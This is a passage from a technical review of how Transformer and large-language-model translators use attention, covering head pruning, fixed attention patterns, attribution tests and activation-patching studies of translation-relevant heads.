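In a deletion test, the researchers removed the parts of the audio that each method ranked most important, 5% at a time, and scored how quickly the base model's transcription broke down (higher is better). Attention scored 41.2, and the saliency map scored 52.9 when reduced to the same resolution in time. The full map, which also distinguishes frequencies, scored 91.3. Most of the gap between attention and the full map therefore comes from frequency detail, which cross-attention can't provide because it has only one weight for each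 moment. Text has no frequency dimension, so this limitation doesn't apply to text translation.

### What the gap says about context mixing

The correlations with the encoder's vectors are all higher than those with the audio, as expected from context mixing. The unexplained share, which is one minus the squared correlation, falls by about a third for the base model, from 0.67 to 0.43, but by less than a twentieth for the small model translating Italian into English. The comparison is rough because the two columns concern different maps, but it again suggests that mixing plays a modest role.

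Mixing may also not explain the whole gap. To compare the audio maps with attention, the researchers had to compress them, and they kept the largest value in each time window. They had good reason to, since the resulting maps did better in the deletion test, but using the average instead would have lowered the base model's correlation on the development data from 0.572 to 0.459. That difference of 0.11 is larger than the average gap of 0.09 between the two columns.

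The correlations in the second column also stay well below 1. Mixing inside the encoder can't explain this, because the weights and the saliency scores there refer to the same vectors. Part of the gap probably comes from differences in vector length and from source content that the decoder picked up at earlier steps. The researchers also set an average of 70% of the vectors to zero, which gives the decoder a kind of input it never received in training.

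### Attribution methods are not a ground truth

All these comparisons assume that the attributions are right, but attribution methods often disagree. In the tests by Li and colleagues, two methods that start from the same gradients had perplexities of 15.1 and 197.4. He and colleagues found that removing words one at a time was better than integrated gradients at identifying the single most important word, but worse at choosing two or more. A word can seem unimportant when it alone is removed because another word in the sentence provides the same information.

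Papi and colleagues call their saliency maps a "silver" reference because no gold reference exists. They point out that the maps do very well in the deletion test, but that test favours this kind of map because it sets parts of the audio to zero, which is also how they made the maps.

Errors in the saliency maps make attention weights look like a worse record of the source's influence than they are. If a map correlates at 0.8 with the true influence, and its errors are unrelated to the weights, even perfect weights would correlate with the map at only 0.8. An observed correlation of 0.6 would then correspond to a true one of 0.75. Nobody knows how well these maps correlate with the true influence, so we can't tell from the observed correlations how much influence the weights miss.

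Even a perfect match would not show whether the output depends on the weights. When He and colleagues blanked out a source word, the model recomputed its encoder vectors and all its attention weights before translating, so the drop in BLEU measures dependence on the word, not on the weight it received.

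## Which learned attention patterns can a Transformer translator do without?

A Transformer translator can do without most of its attention heads, and its self-attention works almost as well with fixed weights as with learned ones, provided the network can adapt during training. The model can also work with very few cross-attention heads, but it translates much worse if their weights depend only on word positions.

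Removing a head is a different test from fixing its attention weights, because a removed head contributes nothing, while a head with fixed weights still passes on a weighted average of the words' vectors.

### Removing heads from a finished model

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, switched off heads in a large English-French Transformer without retraining it. The model has six encoder layers and six decoder layers, with 96 heads each for encoder self-attention, decoder self-attention and cross-attention. Each layer adds up the outputs of its 16 heads, and the researchers gave every head a switch, $\xi_h$:

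$$\mathrm{MHAtt}(x, q) = \sum_{h=1}^{16} \xi_h\, \mathrm{Att}_h(x, q)$$

Changing the mask variable $\xi_h$ from 1 to 0 removes attention head $h$. The first experiment removed one encoder head at a time. With all its heads, the model scored 36.05 BLEU, and only 8 of the 96 removals changed that score significantly. Four of those eight raised it, and the largest loss was 0.53 points.

A head that seems unimportant in this test may still be useful. If two heads supply the same information, the model can lose either one but not both. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports that some heads in a translating language model attend to a relevant word, but strengthening that attention doesn't improve accuracy, and suggests redundancy as the reason.

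Michel and colleagues therefore tried a harsher test, removing every head in a layer except the best one. The table shows how BLEU changed when they did this to a single layer.

| Layer | Encoder self-attention | Decoder self-attention | Cross-attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.31 | −0.03 | +0.24 |
| 2 | −0.16 | +0.12 | +0.06 |
| 3 | +0.12 | +0.18 | +0.05 |
| 4 | −0.15 | +0.17 | −0.24 |
| 5 | +0.02 | −0.04 | −1.55 |
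| 6 | −0.36 | +0.24 | −13.56 |

Most layers can lose 15 of their 16 heads with little effect, but removing 15 from the last cross-attention layer lowers BLEU to about 22.5. These figures are slightly optimistic because the same sentences were used to pick the best head and to test it. When the chosen heads were tested on other sentences, keeping only one head in the last cross-attention layer lowered BLEU by 18.89 points.

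The unfamiliar input created by removing heads can't fully explain this drop, since the other layers also lost 15 heads. The layer's position may matter more, because no later layer can add source content that it leaves out. In the German-English model that Kobayashi and colleagues examined, the later decoder layers were also the ones that put their weight on the source of the next word.

To prune heads across the whole model, Michel and colleagues ranked them by

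$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\,\mathrm{Att}_h(x)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\, \mathrm{Att}_h(x)}\right|,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the model's prediction error. This estimates how much the error would change if the head's output disappeared. The model could lose about 20% of its heads without noticeable harm, but BLEU dropped sharply after that.

They then pruned each kind of attention separately. The model still scored around 30 BLEU with only 20% of the heads left in either encoder or decoder self-attention. Removing more than 60% of the cross-attention heads ruined the translations.

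### Letting the model adapt to fewer heads

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, also started from trained models but kept training them while heads disappeared. Their English-Russian Transformers had 48 heads of each kind. They multiplied each head's output by a learned gate, $g_h$, and added a penalty for open gates to the usual training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_h \big(1 - P(g_h = 0)\big)$$

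The gates are random during training, which makes it possible to learn the probability that each one closes. Nearly every gate ended up fully open or fully closed. A larger $\lambda$ closes more gates.

In one experiment, the researchers pruned heads only from the encoder and kept the decoder's parameters fixed, so that the decoder could not compensate for the lost heads. On data from WMT, an annual translation competition, the pruned model stayed within 0.15 BLEU of the full model with only 10 of the 48 encoder heads. On film subtitles, which are shorter and simpler, it lost 0.25 BLEU with four encoder heads left.

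The heads that lasted longest mostly had recognizable roles. Positional heads put their largest weight on the word before or after the current one at least 90% of the time. Syntactic heads followed grammatical relations. On the WMT data, the best head for linking a verb to its object found the object in 78% of cases, compared with 41% for always choosing the most common relative position. One head in the first layer usually pointed to rare words.

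As pruning continued, some positional heads also began to track grammatical relations, so these roles are not permanently tied to particular heads. Because the pruned model learned new attention patterns, the original model may have used the heads that were removed, even though the pruned model scored well without them.

The researchers also pruned all three kinds of attention together. For comparison, they trained models from scratch with the same number of heads in each layer as the pruned models.

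| Data | Encoder heads | Decoder self-attention heads | Cross-attention heads | BLEU after pruning | BLEU from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | 48 | 48 | 48 | – | 29.6 |
| WMT | 14 | 31 | 30 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| WMT | 8 | 13 | 15 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| WMT | 5 | 9 | 12 | 28.90 | 28.41 |
| Subtitles | 48 | 48 | 48 | – | 32.4 |
| Subtitles | 13 | 17 | 31 | 32.23 | 31.98 |
| Subtitles | 6 | 9 | 13 | 32.27 | 31.84 |

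Removing 69 of the WMT model's 144 heads did not lower its BLEU score, and with only 26 heads left the score fell by just 0.7 points. Michel and colleagues could remove only about a fifth of the heads before quality suffered. The models and the ways of choosing heads differ, but the main reason for the gap is probably that the WMT model could adapt to the loss of heads through further training.

Cross-attention kept the most heads in nearly every case, so it again looks like the most important kind. But it stands out much less than in the finished English-French model, where removing over 60% of the cross-attention heads was catastrophic. Here, a cut that removed 75% of them, along with other heads, lowered the score by 0.7 points. Voita and colleagues also found that the surviving cross-attention heads were mostly in the higher decoder layers, which fits the large loss from removing heads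 in the last layer of the English-French model.

Models trained from scratch with few heads scored up to half a BLEU point lower than pruned models with the same layout. Extra heads therefore seem to help a model learn, even if they can be removed after training. Michel and colleagues found related evidence in a smaller German-English model. When they removed heads during the first two passes through the training data, BLEU fell in proportion to the number removed. From the tenth pass on, they could remove up to 40% of the heads and the model kept 85 to 90% of its score.

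Theoretical work offers some reasons for this surplus of heads. The simplified attention model in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) needs only about one head per hidden feature. *A Capacity-Based Rationale for Multi-Head Attention* (2025) argues that using several heads keeps different relations from interfering with each other, as long as each head's vectors have enough entries.

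Encoder self-attention can't be pruned heavily in every task. In a speech recognizer studied in *Pruning as Regularization* (2025), it failed when more than 50% of it was pruned, while pruning half of the decoder self-attention reduced the word error rate by a fifth.

### Self-attention with fixed weights

Since many surviving heads attend to a neighbouring word, a network may not need to learn those patterns. In *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, You, Sun and Iyyer (2020) trained Transformers whose self-attention weights depend only on position. Each head uses a fixed bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Half of the encoder heads centre the curve on the previous word and half on the next word. The decoder heads centre it on the previous or the current word.

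When a head that attends to the left processes "Hemd" in "ein rotes Hemd", it gives "rotes" a weight of 0.40 and "ein" and "Hemd" 0.24 each. The weights add up to less than 1 because the curve extends beyond the start of the sentence. The head would use the same weights when processing the third word of any other three-word phrase. The model still learns the value vectors that these weights multiply.

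The table compares fully learned attention with three simplified versions. The last column shows a model with fixed self-attention and only one learned cross-attention head, in the last decoder layer.

| Direction and training pairs | All learned | Self-attention fixed | All attention fixed | One learned cross-attention head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-German, 0.2 million | 30.0 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 28.2 |
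| German-English, 0.2 million | 34.4 | 34.8 | 25.7 | 33.3 |
| English-Japanese, 0.2 million | 20.9 | 20.7 | 10.6 | 18.5 |
| Japanese-English, 0.2 million | 11.6 | 10.9 | 6.1 | 10.1 |
| English-Romanian, 0.6 million | 33.0 | 32.9 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| Romanian-English, 0.6 million | 33.1 | 32.8 | 26.2 | 31.7 |
| English-German, 4.5 million | 26.8 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| English-French, 10.5 million | 40.3 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 37.1 |

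Using fixed instead of learned weights throughout self-attention changed BLEU by +0.4 to −1.2 points, but removing self-attention lowered the English-Romanian score from 33.0 to 27.0. The translator therefore needs to mix information between positions, but it hardly needs to learn the mixing weights.

The choice of fixed pattern still affects translation quality. Uniform weights in the encoder lowered BLEU in preliminary tests. When every self-attention head in the lowest and highest layers attended to the left, the smaller English-German model scored 27.4 BLEU instead of 30.3.

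Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, fixed attention patterns only in the encoder. In each layer, seven of the eight heads had fixed patterns, such as "previous word", "next word" or "everything further to the left", while the eighth remained learnable. Decoder self-attention and cross-attention stayed fully learned, so the experiment didn't test whether cross-attention is an exception.

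With 2.9 million training pairs, the fixed patterns lowered BLEU from 25.02 to 24.63 for English-German and from 30.99 to 30.61 for German-English. With 11.5 million pairs, BLEU fell by 0.2 and 0.6 points. But in four translation directions with 90,000 to 159,000 pairs, fixed patterns raised BLEU by 1.2 to 3.0 points. A small dataset may not be enough to learn even these simple patterns well.

The gain on small datasets may partly reflect a weak baseline. On the small German-English dataset, fixing the patterns raised BLEU from 30.86 to 32.95, but a carefully tuned system from other researchers had reached 33.60. You et al. saw almost no gain on similar amounts of data, perhaps because their smaller Transformer was less prone to overfitting.

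BLEU also misses some losses in accuracy. You et al. tested whether the larger English-German model gave a correct translation a higher probability than one with a planted error. With fixed self-attention, accuracy on subject-verb agreement fell from 87.5% to 85.8%, and the gap widened with the distance between the two words. Accuracy in detecting a missing "nicht" (not) fell from 94.0% to 91.4%. Learned self-attention seems to help most when a word depends on something far away.

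### What a retrained model shows

You et al. trained all these models with fixed attention weights from the start, and the rest of each network may have learned to compensate. The scores therefore don't show that an ordinary Transformer makes no use of the self-attention weights it learns.

You et al. found evidence that a Transformer translator relies more on its feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, when its self-attention weights are fixed rather than learned. In four-layer English-Romanian models, the two kinds of network scored nearly the same when intact, but removing the feed-forward layers lowered the score by 3.2 BLEU points with fixed self-attention and 1.8 points with learned self-attention.

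Raganato and colleagues' finished German-English model seems to have used its learned eighth encoder head, although a model trained without a learned head there did equally well. Switching the head off in the finished model lowered BLEU by 0.78 points. A model trained with that head always attending to the last word scored 30.56, practically the same as the 30.61 with a learned head. The two changes aren't identical, since a head that attends to the last word still supplies something.

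A trained model depends more on this head when its decoder is weaker. With one decoder layer instead of six, switching the head off lowered the score by 4.05 points. Raganato and colleagues suggest that a deeper decoder can compensate for what the encoder fails to provide. The head also helped the six-layer model choose between meanings of ambiguous words. Without it, accuracy on one test fell from 83.4% to 81.6%.

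Networks can even benefit from training with some attention weights missing. In *DropAttention*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2019) set randomly chosen weights to zero during training and rescaled the others to add up to 1. English-German BLEU rose from 27.30 to between 27.87 and 28.32, depending on the settings. The finished models used all their weights, so the result doesn't show how well they would translate without some of them, but it suggests that relying too heavily on a few weights can make translation worse.

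Engineers who want faster translation need a replacement that works well, but they don't need to explain the original model. *Efficient Inference For Neural Machine Translation* (2020) replaces decoder self-attention with light recurrent units and prunes heads for speed, retraining the model after each change.

### Cross-attention with fixed weights

Using a fixed pattern for cross-attention is harder because source and target sentences have different lengths. You et al. multiplied each target position by the average ratio of source length to target length and centred the bell curve on or next to the resulting source position. This works well for "a red shirt", because "red" and "rotes" are both the second word, but badly when the languages order their words differently.

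Models with all attention fixed scored 4.7 to 10.3 BLEU points below the fully learned models. English-Japanese lost about half of its score and English-French about an eighth. Word order is a likely reason for the difference, since Japanese usually puts the verb at the end, but the French model was also larger and had far more training data. Model size or training data also matters, since English-German lost 30% of its score in the small set-up and 19% in the large one. The loss also grew with sentence length, possibly because the fixed position is further from the right word in long sentences.

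A single learned cross-attention head recovered much of the loss. Models with one such head scored 1.1 to 3.3 points below the fully learned ones, even though their self-attention was fixed. In the trained English-French model, removing all but one head from the last cross-attention layer lowered the score by 13.56 points, although the other five cross-attention layers were intact. A model trained from the start with one cross-attention head can evidently pass far more of the necessary information through it.

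A Transformer translator can do without many of its cross-attention heads, but it needs the ability to choose source positions according to the content of the sentence. This is consistent with Vashishth and colleagues' finding that shuffling the cross-attention weights in a trained Transformer damaged its translations.

You et al. never tested fixed cross-attention with learned self-attention. A learned encoder might move the content of "rotes" to the position with the largest fixed weight, which would make fixed cross-attention less harmful. You et al. also suggest that the decoder's feed-forward layers might be unable to compensate for fixed self-attention and fixed cross-attention together. Losses in different parts of the network can compound. Removing all self-attention lowered the score by 6 points when cross-attention was intact, but by about 15 points when only one cross-attention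 head was left.

### Feed-forward networks in place of attention

In *Rethinking Attention*, Bozic, Dordevic and colleagues (2023) replaced attention with small feed-forward networks, which are more flexible than a fixed pattern. They trained the networks to imitate the attention components of a trained Transformer, using translated talks from the IWSLT2017 dataset. In a short version of the paper, Dordevic, Bozic and colleagues (2024) report that these "attentionless Transformers" can rival the original design.

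A feed-forward network trained to copy the original attention mechanism computes no attention weights, so there are none to plot, but its output still depends on the words in the sentence. If the imitation succeeds, it shows that another kind of network can do attention's job, not that the job is unnecessary. The feed-forward networks also require a maximum sentence length, which the researchers set at 50, whereas attention can handle sentences of any length.

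### Attention maps from another model

Nourbakhsh and colleagues took maps of the source words' contributions from a trained translator, the teacher, and fed them into new models, the students. They trained the students on 220,000 sentence pairs per language pair, with the maps in either the encoder self-attention or the cross-attention. They tried eight ways of making the maps, and they either added the maps to the student's own attention scores, averaged the two, multiplied them, or replaced the scores with the maps.

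The table gives BLEU for outright replacement, followed in brackets by chrF, a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap of character sequences. The third and fourth columns use maps made from the teacher's attention, and the last uses whichever of the eight kinds of map lowered BLEU least.

| Direction | Ordinary student | Encoder attention replaced | Cross-attention replaced | Cross-attention replaced, least harmful map |
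|---|---|---|---|---|
| German-English | 25.8 (49.3) | 40.2 (58.5) | 15.7 (42.1) | 24.4 (44.1) |
| French-English | 27.0 (53.0) | 44.4 (63.0) | 16.6 (43.8) | 26.2 (49.9) |
| Arabic-English | 40.7 (66.1) | 60.2 (75.8) | 13.7 (43.2) | 40.0 (62.6) |

When replacing encoder attention brought gains, the maps had drawn on the reference translation and given the encoder hints about the answer. The gains therefore don't mean that students translate better with borrowed weights. Random maps contain no such hints, and they lowered BLEU by 2 to 3 points, which better indicates how well the encoder tolerates interference with its learned patterns.

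In cross-attention, the teacher's maps seldom helped, even when they only modified the student's attention scores. The largest gain was 4.7 BLEU points, for French-English, where chrF rose by only half a point. Replacing the student's maps with the teacher's lowered BLEU by 10.1, 10.4 and 27.1 points.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues suspect that the maps become misaligned with the student's output. Suppose the reference is "a red shirt" but the student begins with "a bright". At the third word, the student must attend to "rotes" to produce "red", but the map points to "Hemd" because the third word of the reference is "shirt". An ordinary model would compute new weights based on the words it had already generated, but the student can't because its map is fixed.

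The replacement method also limits how selective cross-attention can be. The researchers rescaled each map to values between 0 and 1, then applied the softmax, so one source word can get at most $e^1/e^0 \approx 2.7$ times the weight of another. In a sentence of 20 source words, a word with a score of 1 gets 12.5% of the weight if all the others have a score of 0. Some of the damage may come from this flattening rather than from the loss of the student's own attention weights.

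Neither explanation accounts for the Arabic-English results. Six of the eight kinds of map lowered BLEU by 26 to 27 points and the other two by less than 2, although all eight went through the same softmax and could become mismatched in the same way. A split this sharp may mean that some students failed to train properly. The 27-point drop is therefore weak evidence about how much a translator needs its own cross-attention weights, and the losses of about 10 points for German and French are probably more representative.

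## Do large language models depend on particular attention heads when they translate?

Large language models depend heavily on a small share of their attention heads when they translate. Removing the right 1% or so of the heads can ruin a translation, while removing the same number at random does much less harm. But different methods identify different heads as important. Most of these experiments test everything a head contributes, so they provide only indirect evidence about its attention weights.

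### Removing a head and changing its weights

As in encoder-decoder models, removing a head tests more than its attention weights. A head adds a weighted sum of vectors to the model's running vector at each position, and changing the weights changes only how those vectors are mixed. Ablation, or switching off a component to see what the model loses, replaces the head's whole output. The replacement is zeros in zero-ablation and the head's average output over many inputs in mean-ablation.

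Suppose the value vectors a head draws on are all alike, so that it adds nearly the same vector at every step, and that this vector makes French words more probable. Zero-ablating the head would then do a lot of harm, but making its attention weights uniform would do almost none. Mean-ablation would also do little harm, because the head's output is always close to its average. So if zero-ablation ruins a translation, the model needed the head's output but may not have needed its particular attention weights.

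### Finding heads with a clean and a corrupted prompt

Activation patching is a way to find the heads that carry a particular kind of information. Lasnier and colleagues used it on open language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families as the models translated between English and ten other languages, in both directions.

Their clean prompt contains five example translations and then a new sentence, without any instruction. If the examples are in English and French and the new sentence is "a red shirt", the model has to infer that a French translation should follow. The corrupted prompt ends with the same sentence, but something is wrong with the examples. The researchers run the model on the corrupted prompt, replace the output of one head $h$ with its average over many clean prompts, and measure how much the probability of the correct next word $y$ recovers:

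$$\Delta_h = \log p(y \mid \text{corrupted prompt, } h \text{ patched}) - \log p(y \mid \text{corrupted prompt})$$

Suppose the correct next word has probability 0.80 after the clean prompt and 0.10 after the corrupted one. If patching one head raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.30, then $\Delta_h = \log 3 = 1.10$. The two prompts differ by $\log 8 = 2.08$ in log probability, so patching this head closes about half of the gap.

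The researchers corrupted the examples in two ways. In the first, the example translations were correct but in a mixture of other languages, so the prompt no longer showed which language to write. The heads that repaired this are called language heads. In the second, the examples were in the right language but unrelated to their source sentences, so the prompt no longer showed that the output should mean the same as the source. The heads that repaired this are called translation heads.

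In each case, only 5 to 10 heads stood out, fewer than 1% of the total, and they were largely the same in all 20 directions. *Focusing on Language* scores heads with gradients instead, and also finds that some heads matter for particular languages and others for languages in general.

Lasnier and colleagues describe the two groups as mostly disjoint. The top 5% of heads on each list had a Jaccard index of 0.13, which is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Each list therefore shares about 23% of its heads with the other. Two random lists of that size would share only about 5%, so the groups overlap much more than chance would predict.

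### Translating without these heads

To test whether the model needs these heads, Lasnier and colleagues set the heads' outputs to zero and gave the model an ordinary instruction to translate sentences they had not used to find the heads. They measured BLEU, MetricX (a neural network's estimate of translation errors, where higher is worse) and the share of outputs in the right language. As a control, they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen heads.

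In the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, removing as few as 1% of the language or translation heads made translations substantially worse by both BLEU and MetricX. The same number of random heads had much less effect. The damage depended on the direction of translation:

| | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| Language heads removed | Quality collapses, and the model mixes languages | Quality declines gradually, and the output stays in English |
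| Translation heads removed | Quality declines gradually, with source text repeated or badly translated | Quality collapses, but the output stays in English |

Without its language heads, the model began one sentence about Aristarchus in French and switched to English after the name. Without its translation heads, it reduced two sentences on the goal and method of science to one French sentence saying that science aims to understand the world around us.

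Lasnier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the large amount of English in the model's training data. A model that writes English by default needs a signal to write French but not English. This explanation fits their finding that patching language heads had a smaller effect when the target language was English.

BLEU probably exaggerates how important language heads are, because a correct translation into Spanish scores close to zero against a French reference. But MetricX also worsened, and in the example the model stopped translating after "Aristarchus", so word matching does not explain all of the damage.

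### Replacing the instruction with a fixed vector

Lasnier and colleagues also tried to make the model translate without any instruction or examples. They averaged each selected head's output over many clean prompts and added the average to the model's running vectors at every step. Using 1% of the language heads and 1% of the translation heads worked about as well as an explicit instruction. The Gemma model averaged 34.9 BLEU from English into the other languages. With five examples in the prompt, it averaged 37.5, but that figure covers all 20 directions.

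With only the translation heads' vectors, the model sometimes translated an English sentence correctly into Chinese or Spanish instead of French. With only the language heads' vectors, it sometimes answered a whole sentence with "Vrai" (true). The two roles aren't strictly separate, though, since the language heads' vectors alone were enough for a French translation in three of the five printed examples.

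The added vectors are the same for every sentence, so they can't contain "red" or "shirt". They can only indicate what to do with the sentence. In a smaller Gemma model, the vocabulary items most similar to the strongest language vector for French included "French", "Québec" and "France". The vectors from translation heads worked even when taken from a different language pair, except in directions that involved Wolof, which the model has barely learned.

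If a constant vector can replace much of what these heads contribute, the model may not need them to compute new attention weights for each word. The experiment doesn't settle this, because the heads remained active while the researchers added the vectors. Mean-ablation with averages from clean prompts would be a better test. If the model could still translate after mean-ablation but not after zero-ablation, it would need the heads' average output but not new weights for each word.

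The content of the sentence must reach the translation through other heads, or through parts of these heads' output that vary from sentence to sentence.

### Heads that respond to the source sentence

Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, looked for heads that carry this content. Instead of corrupting the examples, they swapped the sentence to be translated. They kept a correct translation $r$ fixed and compared its probability after the matching source sentence with its probability after an unrelated one:

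$$M = \log p(r \mid \text{matching source}) - \log p(r \mid \text{unrelated source})$$

A large $M$ means that the translation depends strongly on the source. The researchers then estimated each head's contribution to $M$. To save time, they used a gradient to predict the effect of patching each head, rather than rerunning the model for each one.

The experiment covered 56 translation directions among eight languages, using Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B. In Llama, the strongest heads were mostly in layers 13 and 14 of 32, and nine of the top ten ranked among the 30 most influential heads in every direction. Their effects were about five times as large as in a control where neither sentence matched the translation. So these heads respond to the match between source and translation, rather than simply making fluent text in the target language more likely.

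For each target language, Brinton and colleagues then mean-ablated the ten heads that most favoured correct translations. BLEU fell in all eight target languages in both models. Ablating ten random heads lowered it by roughly half as much, which weakens the evidence that the models depend on those particular heads.

However, their control is stricter than that of Lasnier and colleagues, because they drew the random heads from the same layers as the chosen ones. If all ten chosen heads were in Llama's layers 13 and 14, which have 64 heads in total, a random draw of ten would include one or two of the chosen heads on average, unless the researchers excluded them. The true difference between important and unimportant heads may therefore be larger than a factor of two.

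Mean-ablation replaced each head's output with its average over many translation prompts. That average should preserve much of what the prompts have in common, including the fact that the task is translation, and remove mainly what varies between sentences. Because the replacement still caused damage, these heads seem to contribute information specific to the sentence.

Brinton and colleagues measured the heads' influence only at the last position of the prompt, just before the translation starts. Their ranking can therefore miss a head that retrieves "red" from the source two words into the translation.

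### Heads that find the aligned word

Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Token Alignment Heads*, scored each attention head by the share of target words for which its largest weight falls on the aligned source word. High-scoring heads made up a small fraction of the total in every model they studied, and largely the same ones were active for different language pairs. Removing them sharply reduced translation quality, while removing random other heads had little effect.

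Of these ablations, this one is the most relevant to attention weights, because the heads were identified by their weights. It shows that heads with well-aligned weights are important, but not that the alignment makes them important. Showing that would require an experiment that keeps the heads and moves only their weights to other source words.

Liu and colleagues also found that the number of these heads rose quickly during training, levelled off, and later shrank. The decline resembles what Michel and colleagues and Voita and colleagues found in encoder-decoder models, where some heads helped during training but were unnecessary afterwards.

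### Translating single words

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, studied single words, whose correct output is easier to specify. Each prompt gave an English word, such as "cloud", followed by the name of the target language, such as Chinese. In one corrupted prompt, "Nothing" replaced the language name. They used path patching, a variant of activation patching that changes one head's output while holding other activations at their recorded values, to isolate the route from that head to the predicted word.

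In LLaMA2-7B, fewer than 5% of the attention heads changed the score of the correct word by more than 1%. These heads were mostly in layers 12 to 20 and the last two layers. Translation directions with the same source or target language had over 60% of these heads in common.

Zhang and colleagues then mean-ablated heads one after another, replacing each head's output with its average over the corrupted prompts. For English to Chinese, accuracy dropped considerably when they started with the most important heads, but changed by less than 2% when they removed heads at random. They used the same set of words to find the heads and to test them, which probably exaggerates the contrast somewhat.

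To find out what the important heads do, they looked at weighted value vectors rather than weights alone, following Kobayashi and colleagues. Some heads took most of their content from the source word, some from the language name or the colon after it, and some from neighbouring positions. These roles are easy to recognize in such short prompts, but a prompt with one source word can't show whether a head would take its content from the right word in a long sentence.

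Training the model on another billion tokens of general text noticeably changed which heads mattered for translation, but fine-tuning it on translations changed the set very little.

### Why the methods disagree about which heads matter

Lasnier and colleagues found that their method did not recover the token alignment heads that Liu and colleagues had reported for a small Qwen model. They attribute this to the different aims of the two methods.

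This is because the clean and corrupted prompts both end with "a red shirt". A head that finds "red" when the model should write "rouge" can do so with either prompt, so patching has nothing to repair. The patched output is also an average over many prompts, so it can't contain the word "red" in particular. The head would therefore score near zero even if the translation depended on it completely.

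Each method ranks heads by a different property:

| Heads | What the researchers vary or measure | What a highly ranked head does |
|---|---|---|
| Language heads, Lasnier and colleagues | Language of the example translations | Helps signal the target language |
| Translation heads, Lasnier and colleagues | Whether the examples match their sources in meaning | Helps signal that the output should keep the source's meaning |
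| Important heads, Zhang and colleagues | Cues that call for a translation, such as the language name | Helps produce the translated word |
| Top ten heads, Brinton and colleagues | Sentence to be translated | Helps carry that sentence's content to the start of the translation |
| Token alignment heads, Liu and colleagues | Position of the largest attention weight | Attends to the aligned source word |

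The lists of heads overlap where the methods vary similar things. Lasnier and colleagues' method identified four of Zhang and colleagues' five most important heads for English to Chinese as language heads. This makes sense because replacing the language name with "Nothing" mainly removes information about the target language. But the head that Zhang and colleagues ranked first scored near zero in Lasnier and colleagues' study. Models may use different heads to translate single words and whole sentences, or the two patching methods may give different results for this head.

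A claim that a model depends on "the translation heads" should therefore include the test used to identify them. More than one group of heads can be necessary, just as a translator must both know the target language and read the sentence.

### Whether the heads serve only translation

Brinton and colleagues propose that language models translate by turning the source sentence into a representation shared across languages and tasks, and then writing the target sentence from it. If so, the heads that matter for translation should also matter for tasks in a single language.

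On GlobalMMLU, a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions in many languages, mean-ablating the ten translation-relevant heads reduced the model's preference for the correct answer more than ablating random heads did.

A second test, MultiBLiMP, gives weaker support. It measures the difference between the log probabilities a model assigns to a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one. In Llama, the average difference of 8.64 fell by 0.092 without the ten heads and by 0.069 without random ones. In Aya, it fell by 0.026 without the ten heads and by 0.045 without random ones. The researchers acknowledge that the loss is similar in size to the loss with random heads removed, and conclude that the ten heads are not completely independent of the task.

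The GlobalMMLU result could also have another cause. Brinton and colleagues computed the heads' average outputs from translation prompts. If they inserted those same averages while the model answered knowledge questions, they replaced the heads' normal output with one suited to translation. Lasnier and colleagues showed that adding average outputs of selected heads can push a model towards translating. Averages computed from the knowledge questions would avoid this problem.

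Liu and colleagues report that removing token alignment heads harms translation disproportionately and has varied effects on other multilingual tasks. This is compatible with the GlobalMMLU result, because a head can contribute to several tasks and still matter most for one. The two studies also removed different heads.

Evidence besides the ablations also supports the proposal. When Brinton and colleagues trained Llama on ordinary text, 80% of it in Xhosa and the rest in English, French and German, its Xhosa-English BLEU rose from 16.8 to 24.8. Training on paired sentences raised it to 24.9. Better knowledge of a language evidently improves translation without new translation examples, so translation must use many of the same components that process and generate ordinary text. These results don't show which heads are among those components.

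### Most attention falls outside the source

Even heads that align words well may give the source sentence only a small share of their attention. *AlignAtt4LLM* (Fuxa and Macháček, 2026) describes a system that translates speech while the speaker is still talking. Before the system commits to a target word, it checks which source word has the largest attention weight. If that word lies too far beyond the part of the transcript that is ready for translation, the system waits.

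Earlier systems of this kind used cross-attention, but Fuxa and Macháček adapted the method to Gemma-4 E4B, a decoder-only language model with 336 attention heads. They scored every head as Liu and colleagues had done, using word alignments from another language model, and kept the eight highest-scoring heads for each language pair.

In 78 test prompts, only 17% of the attention in the selected heads fell on source words. Another 81% fell on other positions in the prompt, such as the instruction and the translation so far, and 2% fell on the newly drafted words. Yet in English-to-German translation, the source word with the largest weight was the aligned one for 90.4% of the words tested.

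Both figures can be true because the score compares source words only with one another. Suppose the weights on "a", "red" and "shirt" are 0.02, 0.12 and 0.03, and the remaining 0.83 falls elsewhere in the prompt. The source gets 17% of the attention, but "red" gets 71% of that share. In cross-attention, the three source weights must add up to 1, so the same preference for "red" would appear as a weight of 0.71.

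A small share of attention on the source is therefore weak evidence that a language model is ignoring it. The 81% may include some indirect use of the source. In this system's prompt, the instruction to translate and the translation so far come after the source, so their vectors can contain source content, unlike those of the system instructions, which come before it.

Averaging over all heads hides much of the pattern. When all 336 heads were averaged, the share of correctly aligned words fell from 90.4% to 68.5%. *Salute the Classic* (2024) gives a more extreme example, in which a model based on Llama 2 translates "Heute gehe ich in den Park" into English. When attention was averaged over all 32 layers, every target word attended mainly to "in". The paper suggests that such a token may serve as an anchor where the model gathers information. But in a decoder-only model, the vector for "in"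 can't contain information from "den Park", which comes later, so the model must have got the information for "park" from somewhere other than that vector.

Fuxa and Macháček found evidence of word alignment in a few heads, but they did not change any attention weights, so their results are not evidence that the models depend on those weights.

### Whether other parts of the model compensate

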